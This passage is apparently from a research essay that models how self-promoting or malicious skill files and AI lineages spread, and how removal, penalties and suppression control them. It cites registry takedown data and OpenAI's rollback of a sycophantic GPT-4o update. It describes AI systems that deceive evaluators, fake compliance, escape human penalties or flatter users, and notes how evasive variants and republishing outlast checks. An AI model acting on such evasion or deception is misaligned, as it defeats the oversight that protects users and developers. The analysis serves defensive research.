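This comparison assumes that each check could catch any copy, including those that earlier checks missed. In practice, a scanner that overlooks a file this week will probably overlook it next week, and a copy on a private computer stays out of reach. The outcome then depends on whether the surviving copies can spread. If a harmful file reaches new hosts only through a public registry, deleting its listing reduces *h*, its rate of horizontal spread, to zero. The installed copies then dwindle because their hosts leave fewer successors. But B copies itself into new projects, so it could keep growing in number even after every registry had removed it.

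### Removing a file or retiring its host

Developers can also retire whole agents that work badly. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, shows why this may not be enough. It divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a general form, in which one part comes from selection and the other from differences between parents and offspring. Applied to components and their hosts, it becomes

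change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the share of an agent's skill files that contain the component, *w* is the number of successors the agent leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the change in that share from the agent to its successors. The covariance measures change between hosts, and is negative if agents with more of the component leave fewer successors. The other term measures change within host lines, averaged over agents and weighted by how many successors each leaves.

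Suppose half of all agents have the self-promoting line in 20% of their files and leave 1.1 successors each, while the other half have it in 60% and leave 0.9. The average share is 40%, and selection between hosts lowers it by 2 percentage points. If the line also gets copied into other files, so that every successor has it in 10 percentage points more of its files than its predecessor did, the average rises to 48%, even though the agents with more copies leave fewer successors.

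To hold the average at 40% by retiring agents, a developer would have to let the cleaner agents leave three times as many successors as the others (1.5 each versus 0.5). Deleting the line from files acts directly on the within-host term and lets the developer keep agents that are otherwise good.

Files that arrive from unrelated agents also count as change within host lines, because they make successors differ from their predecessors. This is how independent transmission enters the equation. If every successor received exactly its predecessor's files, Δ*z* would be zero, and a component that harmed its hosts could only decline. In the t-haplotype, the two terms balance, because it gains within mice by ending up in more than its fair share of sperm and loses between mice by harming those with two copies.

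### When incomplete removal favours evasion

A common worry about controlling AI is that incomplete control selects for whatever the controllers miss. This can happen in the removal model, where B displaces A if nothing is removed. If a check every eight weeks catches 90% of B's copies but only 20% of A's, the number of B's copies changes by a factor of 0.43 from one check to the next and the number of A's by 1.14, so B dies out while A grows.

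A need not contain anything designed to hide it, because it only occasionally recommends itself in a report, which people notice less than a file that copies itself everywhere. The hosts are better off with A than with B here, since A reduces their successors by 5% and B by 20%. A version that behaves like B but is as hard to notice as A would be more worrying. It would beat A as long as it grew by more than 4.5% a week, so it could still win even if concealment removed most of B's advantage in spreading.

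However, a component can have an advantage over other variants and still disappear. If the platform caught 40% of A's copies instead of 20%, the number of copies of A would fall by 15% every eight weeks. A would decline more slowly than B, but both would eventually disappear.

An evasive version also has to arise before B disappears. With 90% removal, 1,000 copies of B fall to 430 after one check, and it takes nine checks, or 72 weeks, to get below one copy. Somebody could easily make a less noticeable version in that time. With 98% removal, it takes only three checks, or 24 weeks, and there are far fewer copies left to edit.

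Removal also doesn't favour evasion if it catches every variant equally often, because the variant that spreads fastest still wins. This can happen when a platform deletes everything a dishonest publisher has uploaded instead of judging files one at a time, since well-hidden files are then removed along with obvious ones. Publishers who spread their files over many accounts then have the advantage.

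### Two models of human control

In Harris's model, people have complete control over which AI systems reproduce. The AIs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each design receives. Harris treats this computing power as the design's fitness. A line never returns to an earlier design, so evolution follows an endless tree. This differs from DNA, in which a mutation can reverse an earlier one.

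People can only choose among the designs that the AIs produce, so even complete control over that choice doesn't guarantee improvement. If each AI can design only worse successors, fitness falls. A design's long-term success also depends on how well its descendants design their own successors, so a design with many immediate successors can still die out.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have some minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement while other lines keep changing. Even then, a small share of bad designs can keep appearing, which matters if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

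Harris then supposes that people allocate resources partly by their own judgement, so an AI gains both from real ability and from deceiving its evaluators. If ability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3, and AIs inherit the two traits independently, the population approaches a fitness of 13, with as much deception as possible. An equally able but honest AI is outcompeted because its fitness is only 10.

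Here people control all reproduction and still select for deception, because deception is part of what they reward. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, although AIs could still exploit faults in the tests.

The model leaves out merging and the reuse of parts, so nothing in it can spread separately from a whole system. It shows that selection by developers can push in the wrong direction, but not whether that selection is stronger than a component's own spread.

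Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, give people less reliable control. Before an AI can reproduce, people judge whether it helps them or is "self-directed", meaning that it puts all its resources into its own replication. An AI that they judge self-directed loses a share of its copies. Their main example has four types of AI:

- The *self-directed* type makes no attempt to avoid the penalty.
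- The *compliant* type gives up 10% of its growth to help people.
- The *display* type is self-directed but gives up 15% to look compliant.
- The *escape* type gives up 20% to replicate where people cannot penalise it.

People misjudge the self-directed and compliant types 10% of the time. The table shows how fast each type grows compared with a self-directed AI that faces no penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest |
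|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Display |

Selection favours compliance only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A harsher penalty backfires because people sometimes impose it on compliant AIs by mistake but never on AIs that fake compliance or escape. In Lo and Zhao's formula, halving the error rate to 5% removes the upper limit, so even the harshest penalty favours compliance. But if looking compliant is less of a burden than complying, no penalty favours compliance.

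Most of the paper concerns what happens without such penalties. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all, and they may need people to restore them. If people restore the copies that have helped them, helping works as insurance. In the simplest case, people restore only helpful copies and AIs cannot restore themselves. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, *k* the share of growth that helping costs, and *f* the share of copies that help. Apart from terms that don't involve *f*, the long-run growth rate is

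*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *kf*)

which is highest when *f* = *p*/*k*, or when every copy helps if *p*/*k* exceeds 1. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, selection favours a lineage in which a fifth of the copies help. A lineage in which none do grows faster until the first failure, which wipes it out.

The insurance loses its value if AIs can recover without people. With the same numbers, selection favours no helping at all once AIs can provide about a fifth as much restoration as people do. The same happens if people are less than about 86% accurate in choosing which copies to restore.

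People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who don't check do better than those who do. Compliance also doesn't last once penalties end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way. If helping lowers an AI's fitness by 5% a cycle and brings no reward, the abundance of fully helpful AIs relative to self-directed ones falls by about 92% in 50 cycles. In the removal model, B would begin to overtake A again if the platform stopped checking before the last copy of B was gone.

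Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate. The lineages they model are also whole AI systems rather than components. But a firm that changes its base model faces a similar choice about its skill files, since it can reinstall the useful ones and leave out the rest.

### Removals from skill registries

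Public registries provide some real values for the removal model. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 skills that were on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw agents, on April 20, 2026, and confirmed 627 as malicious. On July 15, about twelve weeks later, only 23 of those 627 were still identifiable there. About 96% had disappeared, though the two dates don't show how quickly each one did.

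Ordinary skills disappear much more slowly. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 97.5% of the skills listed on ClawHub on June 22 were still there on July 14. At that rate, about 9% would disappear in twelve weeks. Removing 96% in twelve weeks would be enough to make B shrink, since the threshold is about 89%. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports an even higher removal rate, with registries removing all 157 malicious skills that it had confirmed in a January snapshot.

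These rates apply to skills that researchers had already identified as malicious, so they overstate the share of all malicious skills that a registry removes. *Do Not Mention This to the User* treats its count of 157 malicious skills as a minimum, because 93.2% of a sample of its unconfirmed candidates contained dormant triggers.

Xiong and Zhang tested how well ClawHub's three automatic scanners identify skills that need human review, a broader category than malicious skills. Two annotators with experience in software security examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and marked those that needed review. The best scanner, which uses a language model, caught 61% of the marked skills and the worst caught 22%, with results weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample came.

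The published figures imply that the three scanners together missed about 35% of the skills they should have flagged, and that deleting every skill flagged by any scanner would have removed about 31% of the skills that the annotators considered acceptable. In Lo and Zhao's model, a false-alarm rate that high would make severe penalties counterproductive if hiding is easy enough.

Removing 65% of B's copies every eight weeks would not stop B, because the threshold is 77%. The average also doesn't show how uneven detection may be. If the scanners always miss the same files, they remove some variants almost completely and leave others alone, which favours evasion most.

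Checking also has to keep up with the registry's growth. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, so a review team of fixed size could give each skill only about half as much attention by the end. But the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of downloads, so reviewers who start with those can cover almost half of the copying through the registry. Users give reviewers little help, since 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Lo and Zhao's argument about checking may explain this, because whoever reviews a skill does the work for everyone else who might install it.

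Attackers can also replace what a registry removes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that analysts traced at least 1,184 skills from the ClawHavoc campaign to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing a skill required only the skill file and an account more than a week old. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers republished the same malicious skills under new names and authors.

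Such uploads add copies even when the component isn't spreading on its own. If attackers uploaded 100 new copies of B after every eight-week check that removed 90%, the number would settle at about 175 instead of falling to zero. Blocking the accounts stops both the old files and the new uploads, at least until the attackers open new accounts. *From Instructions to Exploits* found that every malicious skill from the two largest malicious publishers was gone by July.

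All these figures count listings, not installed copies, many of which probably remain in use after a registry deletes the original.

The hardest value to find is *g*, because nobody has measured the weekly growth of a selfish component outside an experiment. ClawHub's total grew by about 5% a week, slightly faster than A, but that figure counts new skills of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how fast any one skill spreads.

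### OpenAI's rollback and the limits of recall

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can act much faster than a registry. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had seen that the model was behaving badly, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the update was gone for everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a week. Here *c* was close to 100%, and the update had no means of spreading in the meantime.

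But OpenAI's own selection had favoured the flattery. Developers adjust a model during training by rewarding some answers over others, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The new version did well in prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released it.

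Harris's model describes this kind of failure, in which people control the process completely and their approval rewards harmful behaviour. OpenAI corrected the mistake after a few days of real use, then added tests for flattery. It had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks, so the flattery might have lasted much longer without an emergency rollback. The rollback removed only what the update had added, and the earlier version of GPT-4o went on producing spiral personas until OpenAI retired the model.

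No developer can recall open weights in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their release irreversible and notes that developers cannot ensure users adopt a corrected version. Systems built on a published model also inherit its flaws. Hosting sites can delete a model, which keeps many casual users from getting it, but other copies may survive. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studied altered open-weight models that other accounts had repackaged an average of 2.4 times each, so deleting only the originals would remove about 29% of the known versions.

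A developer with closed weights has less control over the prompts and skill files that run on its model than over the model itself. OpenAI can withdraw a version of GPT-4o, but it can't withdraw a text file on a user's computer, and that file may work just as well with another company's model. The developer can still change how its model responds to such text for all its users at once. If OpenAI's planned training against self-copying prompt injections works, it will reduce their spread in every agent that uses the new models, without anyone having to find the copies.

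### How genomes suppress selfish elements

Genomes restrain selfish elements even though nobody is looking for them. Leigh called the other genes a "parliament" because they benefit from suppressing a harmful element and vastly outnumber it. In Scott and West's model, a suppressor spreads if the element harms the organism more than suppressing it does. Weak elements can therefore persist, but they do little damage. Strong ones lose their advantage and disappear, usually fastest when they are strongest. Selection on the elements themselves favours greater harm, so they tend to become harmful enough for suppressors to spread.

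An organism can suppress a selfish gene with very little loss of fitness. In fruit flies, a suppressor called *nmy* destroys the RNA copies of a gene that distorts the sex ratio, probably with negligible harm to the fly.

Scott and West also calculated how much harm remains when new selfish elements keep appearing. Suppose that an unsuppressed element distorts a trait by an amount *k*, and that a share θ of the genes would gain from the distortion. If selfish elements and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is roughly

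*k* × θ / (1 − θ)

In the bacterium *E. coli*, plasmids carry about 3.6% of the genes on average. If distorting a trait benefited only the plasmids, the trait would therefore show about 4% of the full distortion.

Evidence from nature supports the importance of suppressors, but they don't always stop selfish genes. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains of fruit flies for resistance to a driver that kills rival sperm. Flies could resist by losing the DNA sequence the driver targets, but the researchers found widespread suppressors instead. *Ancient gene drives* describes other drivers that have escaped both suppression and extinction and may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

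Developers will probably leave A alone if checking for it takes more resources than the damage justifies, much as a weakly harmful element can persist in a genome.

However, Scott and West assume that a suppressor still works after the element becomes more harmful, because its DNA sequence has hardly changed. A scanner that detects one self-promoting sentence may miss a more harmful one in different words. Suppressor genes also spread by themselves, because organisms that carry them have more surviving offspring. Defensive text for AI agents, such as the short warning that made agents almost immune to the messages in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, could spread too. But somebody has to choose to install it, because an agent's files don't depend on the agent's survival as genes depend on an organism's.

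### Measuring when a deployment can evolve

Rana and Singh want developers to check an AI agent for their five properties in an "evolvability risk assessment" before releasing it. They consider this urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompts, skills and memory during one continuous run.

Apart from forbidding agents to deploy themselves or acquire cloud computers, they would require developers to:

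- sign each version of an agent so that they can revoke it
- run agents in a restricted environment
- keep independent logs of risky tool use
- test whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions

The requirements that Rana and Singh call thresholds are rules that a deployment either meets or breaks. They don't set a limit on how fast a component may spread or a minimum share of its copies that a developer must be able to disable. The removal model could supply such a number. The ancestry records that Rana and Singh also propose would show how many new copies a component leaves each week, which gives *g*. A practice recall with a harmless test file would show what share of copies the developer can disable and how long that takes.

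The developer could then check whether *g*ᵀ × (1 − *c*) is safely below 1. If a file's copies double every week, a recall that takes one week has to disable more than half of them, and one that takes four weeks has to disable almost 94%.
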